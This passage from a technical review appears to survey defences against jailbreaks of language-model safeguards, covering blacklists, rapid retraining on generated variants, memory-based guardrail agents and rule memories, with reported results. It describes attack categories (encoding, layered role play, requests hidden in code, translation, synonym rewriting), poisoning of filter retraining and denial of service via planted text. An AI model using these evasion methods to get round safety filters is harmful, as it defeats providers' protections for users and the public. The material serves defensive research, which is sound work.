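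Attackers may not need to add anything to the list to deny service to a user. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) describes planting text in a particular user's prompt template so that the safeguard rejects every request. With a blacklist, any known entry could serve as the planted text. The service can help the victim by identifying the passage that caused the match, but the same message would let an attacker learn what is on the list.

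### Testing entries before they take effect

The obvious safeguard is to compare each proposed entry with a collection of legitimate inputs and reject it, or narrow its radius, if it matches too many. Chung and Mok considered this impractical in 2006 because of the memory and time required. Neither is much of an obstacle now for a list of embeddings. Comparing one entry with a million stored prompts takes about a billion multiplications, which an ordinary processor can do in well under a second.

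Their other objection still holds, because an attacker can target legitimate inputs that don't exist yet, such as requests for a news page with next month's date in its address. A filter that blocks those requests matches nothing in today's traffic, so it passes the test. In a follow-up paper, Chung and Mok describe two more attacks that such a test can't stop, and argue that the weakness is more fundamental than a missing check. The defender therefore has to repeat the test as new traffic arrives and investigate any older entry that suddenly starts matching.

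A random sample can also miss a narrow attack. If one legitimate prompt in 100,000 concerns the targeted subject, a sample of 10,000 has about a 10 per cent chance of containing such a prompt. Testing each subject or group of customers separately would work better. While the tests run, the new entry can use exact matching, which stops exact repeats of the attack without blocking anything else.

Requiring several reports before listing an input helps only if the reports are independent. Chung and Mok note that an attacker can defeat a comparison between sites by attacking all of them at once, and someone with enough accounts can file any number of complaints. They also doubt that human review is practical, because it removes the speed advantage and administrators tend to switch off a system that needs approval for every filter. Reviewing only the entries that match some legitimate traffic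 would take much less work. It also helps if reviewers can read and delete individual entries, as they can in *Membrane*.

### When a higher cost is enough

Suppose preparing a campaign costs *K*, sending each attack costs *m*, and each success is worth *v* to the attacker. If a fraction *s* of the attacks gets past the classifier and the blacklist has coverage *c*, a campaign of *N* attacks is profitable only if

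*v* × *s*(1 − *c*) > *m* + *K*/*N*.

A stateful defence or a probe limit raises *K*, but the attacker can spread a high *K* over many uses. An adversarial image that cost $1,500 to find costs $1.50 per use if it works 1,000 times, but $150 per use if the defender blacklists it after ten. This is the best case for a blacklist, because it only has to stop exact or near copies, and the attacker has to pay for another search to find something different. An attacker who can generate 2,000 scattered attacks from one round of probing, or who prepares attacks on another model, avoids most of that cost.

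Raising the cost is therefore enough when attackers want money, have easier targets elsewhere, and must pay again for each new attack. The defender must also be able to tolerate the attacks that succeed before each listing. A mail service usually can, since a few delivered spam messages do little harm. Raising the cost may not be enough for a language model that could give one determined person dangerous instructions, because *v* may be very large and that person needs only one success.

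## Do variants, rules or retraining reach further than the listed samples?

A defender can do more with a confirmed attack than blacklist it. Suppose a spam filter delivers a message advertising a "SA1E" and a recipient reports it. The defender can store the message and block anything close to it. They can also generate variants, such as the same offer with "S4LE" or "D1SCOUNT", and treat those as known attacks. They can write a rule that blocks any message with a digit inside an ordinary word. Or they can add the message to the training data, labelled as spam, and retrain the filter.

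A blacklist entry covers the same distance in every direction, including directions no attacker will take. Adding variants extends the coverage only where the defender expects the next attack. A rule checks only the features it specifies, so this one would match a spam message about watches or loans but miss "S ALE". Retraining can in principle identify which features matter, but one new example among thousands may have no effect.

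Some updating is necessary. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that, without updates, LlamaGuard-8B, a language model trained to flag harmful prompts, detected 50 per cent of attacks that wrapped a request in role play, 20 per cent of those that hid it in program code and 12 per cent of those that encoded it.

### Learning from one example

The most direct comparison of these methods is *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024), which tested whether a defence could block a whole type of jailbreak after its operator had seen only a few examples. Two of the six published strategies it used rely on another language model, which refines the prompt in one and leads up to the request over several turns in the other. The remaining four encode the request, hide it in an innocent-looking task, ask the model to relax its rules, or fill the prompt with examples of a model complying.

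The experiment applied every strategy to 100 harmful requests to collect examples, then tested the same strategies on another 100 and altered versions on a third 100. The alterations were changes such as a different encoding or added misspellings. The target models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, each behind a filter, Llama Guard 2, that checked the prompt first. The experiment left out one strategy for GPT-4o because it never worked on that model.

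To generate variants, they gave a successful attack to Llama 3.1 70B. This model summarised the strategy and then wrote a prompt that applied it to a different harmful request. They made 1,000 attempts for each strategy, so six examples could become about 6,000 training prompts. Five defences then used the examples and their variants:

- **Text patterns.** A language model writes a search pattern for each attack, and the system blocks any prompt that matches a pattern.
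- **Retrained filter.** Llama Guard 2 receives further training on the attacks and an equal number of harmless prompts.
- **Embedding classifier.** A simple linear classifier learns to separate the embeddings of attacks from those of harmless prompts.
- **Retrieved examples.** The filter sees the five most similar known attacks alongside each new prompt.
- **Protective text.** The system adds a reminder to the user's prompt, chosen from reminders that neutralised similar attacks.

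After being retrained on one example of each strategy, the filter cut the attack success rate by 99.6 per cent on the same strategies and by 93.6 per cent on altered versions. Text patterns also cut the success rate more than 15-fold on the same strategies, but they and the embedding classifier lost much more of their effect on altered versions than the retrained filter did.

Text patterns are weak because a pattern written for one encoding won't match an attack in another. Like a long blacklist, they also have a problem with false positives. Peng and colleagues kept a pattern only if it matched its own attack and no prompt in a fixed harmless set. Passing that check on 6,000 prompts would show only that a pattern probably matches fewer than 1 in 2,000 legitimate prompts, and the errors of several thousand patterns add up.

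### How much the variants contributed

With no generated variants, the retrained filter let through an average of 12 per cent of attacks across both tests. With 1,000 attempts per strategy, this fell to about 1.3 per cent. The same increase roughly halved the attack success rate against text patterns and the embedding classifier. Protective text was better than the retrained filter or text patterns when there were no variants, but it hardly improved as the number of variants grew.

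These figures also let us estimate roughly what retraining achieved without the variants. If the two tests started from similar success rates, the final rate of 1.3 per cent and the reported cuts imply that about 38 per cent of attacks originally succeeded. Retraining on the bare examples would then have stopped about two-thirds of those attacks, and adding the variants would have stopped most of the rest. The estimate relies on averages over different models, but it suggests that the variants made a substantial difference.

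Generating variants with a 405-billion-parameter model instead of an 8-billion-parameter one reduced the attack success rate against the retrained filter by about 40 per cent, though the rate did not fall steadily as model size increased. The larger model made little difference to the other defences. Generating more variants helped the retrained filter much more than using a larger model.

Some variants were not attacks. One was supposed to ask for instructions for a dangerous device, but asked for a household alarm to warn neighbours in an emergency. Training a filter to reject such prompts could cause false positives, so a defender should check the variants before using them. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a filter used by the security company Sangfor that includes this check. Staff confirm a new technique and describe it with at least 30 examples. One language-model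 agent then generates training data, and another screens the output against the same evidence. Thirty examples take longer to collect than one, but probably give a better picture of what attackers vary.

Sangfor's staff also look for harmful subjects that are new to the filter. A plainly worded question on such a subject has no unusual form to turn into a pattern, and variants of known jailbreaks would not cover it.

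### Refusals of harmless prompts

All five defences in the 2024 test refused more harmless prompts than the original system did. Peng and colleagues plot the refusal rates and call the increases acceptable. They call the increase minimal for the retrained filter, which had the smallest one.

They had adjusted the filter's threshold after training to keep the original refusal rate on the training data, so a stricter setting alone does not explain the large fall in successful attacks. However, the harmless prompts in both training and testing came from one collection, WildChat. They acknowledge that the filter may have done well partly because it had adapted to that collection. It could refuse more prompts on a service whose users write differently.

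### When rapid retraining is enough

The method can generate variants of a successful attack only if somebody or something notices the attack afterwards. In the test, a language model judged whether each answer was harmful, and the defence received only confirmed attacks. Peng and colleagues argue that a provider may be able to spot attacks afterwards even if a thorough review is too slow or expensive to do before sending each answer.

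Retraining comes too late to stop the first jailbreak, so individual failures must also do little harm. Peng and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring, and rewarding people who report new jailbreaks, so that the provider finds more of them before malicious users do.

The 93.6 per cent figure also comes from attackers who did not adapt. Peng and colleagues chose the altered versions in advance, and no attacker revised prompts after testing them against the retrained filter. They did not test attacks on the retraining itself either, although they acknowledge that an attacker might try this. *Rapid Poison* found that tainting 1 per cent of the training data could make the filter reject nearly all harmless prompts of a chosen kind, or miss up to 96 per cent of harmful ones. This matters in practice because Anthropic uses the retraining method in its ASL-3 safeguards, a set of protections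 against dangerous uses of its models.

### Adding missed attacks to a list

Retraining changes a model's weights, which the customer of a closed model usually can't do. Some newer systems instead keep past attacks in an external memory and consult it for each prompt. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that contains an ordinary blacklist. The system stores about 2,400 jailbreak prompts, summaries of 30 research papers about attack strategies, and about 900 harmful answers.

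The system first compares a new prompt with the three stored prompts most similar to it and blocks it if they are close enough. Otherwise, a language model checks whether the prompt follows one of the summarised strategies. If the prompt passes both checks, the system compares the target model's answer with the stored harmful answers. If this check catches an attack, the system adds the prompt to the list.

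The two prompt checks detected 93.1 per cent of attacks on ChatGLM3-6B, a small model, and adding the answer check raised this to 93.9 per cent. The false positive rate was 1.6 per cent on 1,000 harmless prompts. Llama Guard 4, a fixed filter, detected 72.0 per cent of the attacks, with a false positive rate of only 0.1 per cent. The system already held information on several of the attack types. Its summaries covered the papers that introduced them, and its list contained prompts made by two of the methods.

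A better test of how far the list reaches started with empty stores and used no research papers. The system relied only on prompts that its answer check had caught, so the test was close to one of a plain blacklist with approximate matching. It detected 3.3 per cent of attacks at first and 80 per cent after processing about 90 attacks.

The result depended on how varied the attacks were. Strategies that insert different requests into a fixed template were soon almost completely blocked, because their prompts have similar embeddings. Detection was much lower for two strategies in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the prompt. Chang and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of the rewritten prompts. Variety among attacks also limited the blacklist in Sethi and Kantardzic's 2017 experiment. Chang and colleagues don't report how the false positive rate changed as the list grew.

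The automatic updates also depend on the answer check catching attacks that the prompt checks miss. Among attacks that produced harmful answers, the full system's prompt checks missed 13.7 per cent, and the answer check caught only 15.9 per cent of those, so about five in six missed attacks would never be added to the list. The missed attacks were probably the hardest cases, since the prompt checks had already caught the easier ones, but they are also the cases for which new entries would be most useful.

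Some of the false positives came from questionable entries. A harmless request for a one-day tour of Rome matched a stored prompt that asked for a travel itinerary with safety advice. A request for a simple programming exercise matched a stored prompt about a coding mentor. Both stored prompts came from a public jailbreak collection, but the published extracts look harmless. Chang and colleagues describe the matches as conservative, but the collection may have labelled some ordinary prompts as jailbreaks. In that case, the defender should delete those entries instead of adjusting the match radius.

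Chang and colleagues also tried to evade the list by replacing words with synonyms, for up to 20 rounds per prompt. Of 1,440 attacks, 232 escaped the list, but the strategy check stopped most of these, and only 20 (1.4 per cent) produced harmful answers. Without rewriting, 4.9 per cent of the attacks had succeeded, so the rewriting may have damaged them. This doesn't mean that paraphrasing helps the defender, because a real attacker can send both versions and keep whichever works.

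### Storing a model's internal response

Two prompts with little wording in common may still affect a language model in similar ways. *Immunity Memory-Based Jailbreak Detection* (Leng, Zhang and Zhang, 2025) uses this possibility in a memory modelled on the immune system. The memory stores the model's hidden states, rather than text, for both attacks and harmless prompts, and uses the layer where the two groups differ most.

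For each new prompt, the system retrieves the most similar stored states and averages the attacks and the harmless prompts separately. If **a** and **b** are these two averages and **h** is the state of the new prompt, it labels the prompt an attack when

cos(**h**, **a**) > cos(**h**, **b**).

There is no match radius to choose. An attack entry reaches further when the nearest harmless examples are further away. The drawback is that every prompt is labelled as either an attack or harmless, even if it is unlike anything in the memory.

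Two language-model agents then check the label. One drafts a response, and the other judges whether answering or refusing was appropriate. The system can store the result for later use, but first holds it in a temporary memory that the matching step doesn't use.

The abstract reports 98 per cent detection accuracy, but the published results average about 83 per cent across all five models and six types of attack. Detection ranged from 96 to 99 per cent for attacks that add an optimised string of characters, and from 19 to 92 per cent for requests translated into Zulu. Leng and colleagues also report about 85 per cent accuracy on a separate set of jailbreaks that the system had not seen. Accuracy on three collections rose over ten rounds of attacks, and stayed flat when they switched off the updates.

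Their results for Llama 2 7B make it possible to separate the memory's contribution from the agents'. The table gives the share of attacks detected, and the last row averages the other rows.

| Attack | Memory only | Agents only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised string of characters | 76% | 93% | 99% |
| Automatically evolved prompt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Prompt refined by another model | 72% | 57% | 76% |
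| Request split into parts | 55% | 75% | 65% |
| Encoded request | 0% | 88% | 60% |
| Request translated into Zulu | 3% | 16% | 19% |
| Average | 50% | 71% | 70% |

The memory improved detection for four types of attack and worsened it for the other two, so the average hardly changed. It missed every encoded request, and its wrong labels may have misled the agents. GPT-4 agents without any memory averaged 78 per cent, better than agents using a smaller model with the memory.

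The false positive rate is uncertain. The system's scores in the main test are what one would get if every prompt were an attack, and a detector that flagged everything would score perfectly on such a test. Leng and colleagues say false alarms were rare on three other collections, but they give no rate and do not track false alarms as the memory grows. Hidden states are also specific to one model, so an operator who replaces the model must recompute them from the original prompts.

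### Storing a rule

A rule memory records the method of an attack but not its subject. Hu and Hooi (2026), in *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, store each rule as a label, a description of the method and an instruction to refuse. For example, one rule is to refuse harmful instructions requested through several layers of role play, whether the hidden request is about hacking or firearms.

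When a prompt arrives, a language model labels it "benign", gives it one of the labels in the memory, or labels it "other" if it looks like an unfamiliar attack. The system retrieves up to two rules with the same label. If there are none, it looks for rules about similar methods, and then for rules with shared keywords. In another call, the model decides whether to refuse. Afterwards, the model rates the harmfulness of its answer from 1 to 10. If the score is 7 or more and the prompt was not labelled benign, the model writes a new rule or updates an old one. The memory drops duplicates and keeps at most four rules per label.

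Each test began with an empty memory and used one type of attack. The table shows the attack success rate with and without the defence. The rate with the defence includes attacks that succeeded before the first rule existed.

| Method of attack | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layered role play | 14.6% → 3.5% | 28.0% → 3.1% | 25.7% → 0.1% |
| Request hidden in code | 57.0% → 1.4% | 58.0% → 1.9% | 5.1% → 0.8% |
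| Reworded request in a harmless task | 27.0% → 1.1% | 20.7% → 0.8% | 28.5% → 0.1% |
| Reversed text | 30.4% → 0.4% | 45.0% → 0.2% | 10.3% → 0.1% |

On Gemini, the success rate fell to nearly zero after the first batch of 20 attacks. This is good evidence that a rule written for one request can cover others that use the same method. It doesn't show that the rule covers a different method, because the later attacks in each test were all of the same type.

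The lowest rates are hard to explain because the memory starts empty and grows only after the system judges that an attack has succeeded. The attack collection has 520 requests, so a single success would be 0.19 per cent if Hu and Hooi used them all. They counted successes for the table with a different model from the one that judges attacks within the system, and the two models may have disagreed about some answers.

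A comparison with AegisLLM, another multi-agent defence, also makes the benefit of memory less certain. AegisLLM keeps no record between prompts, but on Qwen it reduced the success rates for the same four methods to 1, 4, 2 and 1 per cent. Memory did matter within Hu and Hooi's system, where attacks hidden in code succeeded much more often when the system could not add rules. They also succeeded more often when it applied every rule to every prompt, so choosing the relevant rule is also important.

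Of the three groups, only Hu and Hooi measured false positives before and after filling the memory. They used XSTest, which contains harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. The system refused 3.6 per cent of these when the memory was empty and 9.6 per cent after it had processed all four types of attack. They nevertheless state in the abstract that refusals do not increase as the memory grows.

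They attribute the increase to the classifier mislabelling some harmless prompts as attacks, not to the accumulation of rules. But when the memory is empty, a wrong label has no rule to trigger. Each new rule gives some of those errors an effect, so the accumulation matters to users even if the classifier is no less accurate. Ordinary prompts should cause fewer errors than XSTest, which is deliberately difficult, but a real service would encounter far more than four types of attack.

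All three memories are slower than a blacklist lookup because they call language models. Hu and Hooi's system makes about three times as many model calls as an undefended model and takes 43 per cent longer. GuardrailAgent adds 6.8 seconds to check a prompt and 3.6 to check an answer, while Leng and colleagues report a delay of about 10 seconds. A service could reduce the average delay by checking a blacklist first and running the slower checks only on prompts it doesn't block, but most legitimate prompts would still go through the slower checks.

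### Keeping some features out of the filter

Retraining works only if something still distinguishes attacks from legitimate inputs. Sethi and colleagues propose hiding some useful features from the attacker by leaving them out of the deployed classifier. An attacker who probes the classifier then cannot learn what values those features should have. The defender can watch the hidden features for signs of an attack and use them when retraining.

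They explain the idea with two features that are both 1 for legitimate inputs and both 0 for malicious ones. Suppose the classifier accepts an input if either feature is 1. The defender can stop an attack with the values (1, 0) by switching to the second feature alone, or one with the values (0, 1) by switching to the first. An attack with the values (1, 1) is identical to a legitimate input, so no retrained classifier can separate them without new features. An attacker who chooses at random among the three has a one-in-three chance of picking (1, 1).

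The same calculation for ten features shows what a strict classifier gives away. In each case, the attacker tries random combinations of zeros and ones.

| Classifier accepts an input if | Chance that a probe gets through | Chance that a successful probe is identical to a legitimate input |
|---|---|---|
| All ten features are 1 | 1 in 1,024 | certain |
| At least six features are 1 | 38% | 1 in 386 |
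| One chosen feature is 1 | 50% | 1 in 512 |
| Any feature is 1 | 99.9% | 1 in 1,023 |

With the strict classifier, any successful attack gives the defender nothing useful to retrain on or blacklist. The one-feature classifier lets through half of all probes, but nearly every successful attack has the wrong value for at least one of the other nine features.

Hidden features can also reveal an attack before anybody reports it. The defender can train two classifiers on separate sets of features, deploy one and keep the other private. The two should usually agree about ordinary inputs, so if many inputs suddenly pass the deployed classifier but the private one rejects them, an attacker may have learned only the deployed classifier's features. Sethi and colleagues' adversarial margin density is based on how many successful attacks fall in the region where such classifiers disagree. A high value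 means attackers have imitated only a few features, so the defender has a better chance of detecting them and recovering.

The calculation assumes that attackers begin with random values. A spammer who edits a genuine email starts with legitimate values for every feature, including the hidden ones, and may change only a few. Hiding features would help less against this attacker, unless the sales pitch changes a hidden feature. Hiding features also lets more attacks succeed at the start, because the deployed classifier uses less information than it could.

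Relying on secrecy is another weakness. Sethi and colleagues themselves cite Kerckhoffs's principle, which holds that security should not depend too much on hiding how a system works. An attacker who guesses the hidden features can imitate them without probing. Once the defender retrains the deployed classifier on a hidden feature, the attacker can probe that feature too, so a defender with three features in reserve can recover this way about three times before needing new ones.
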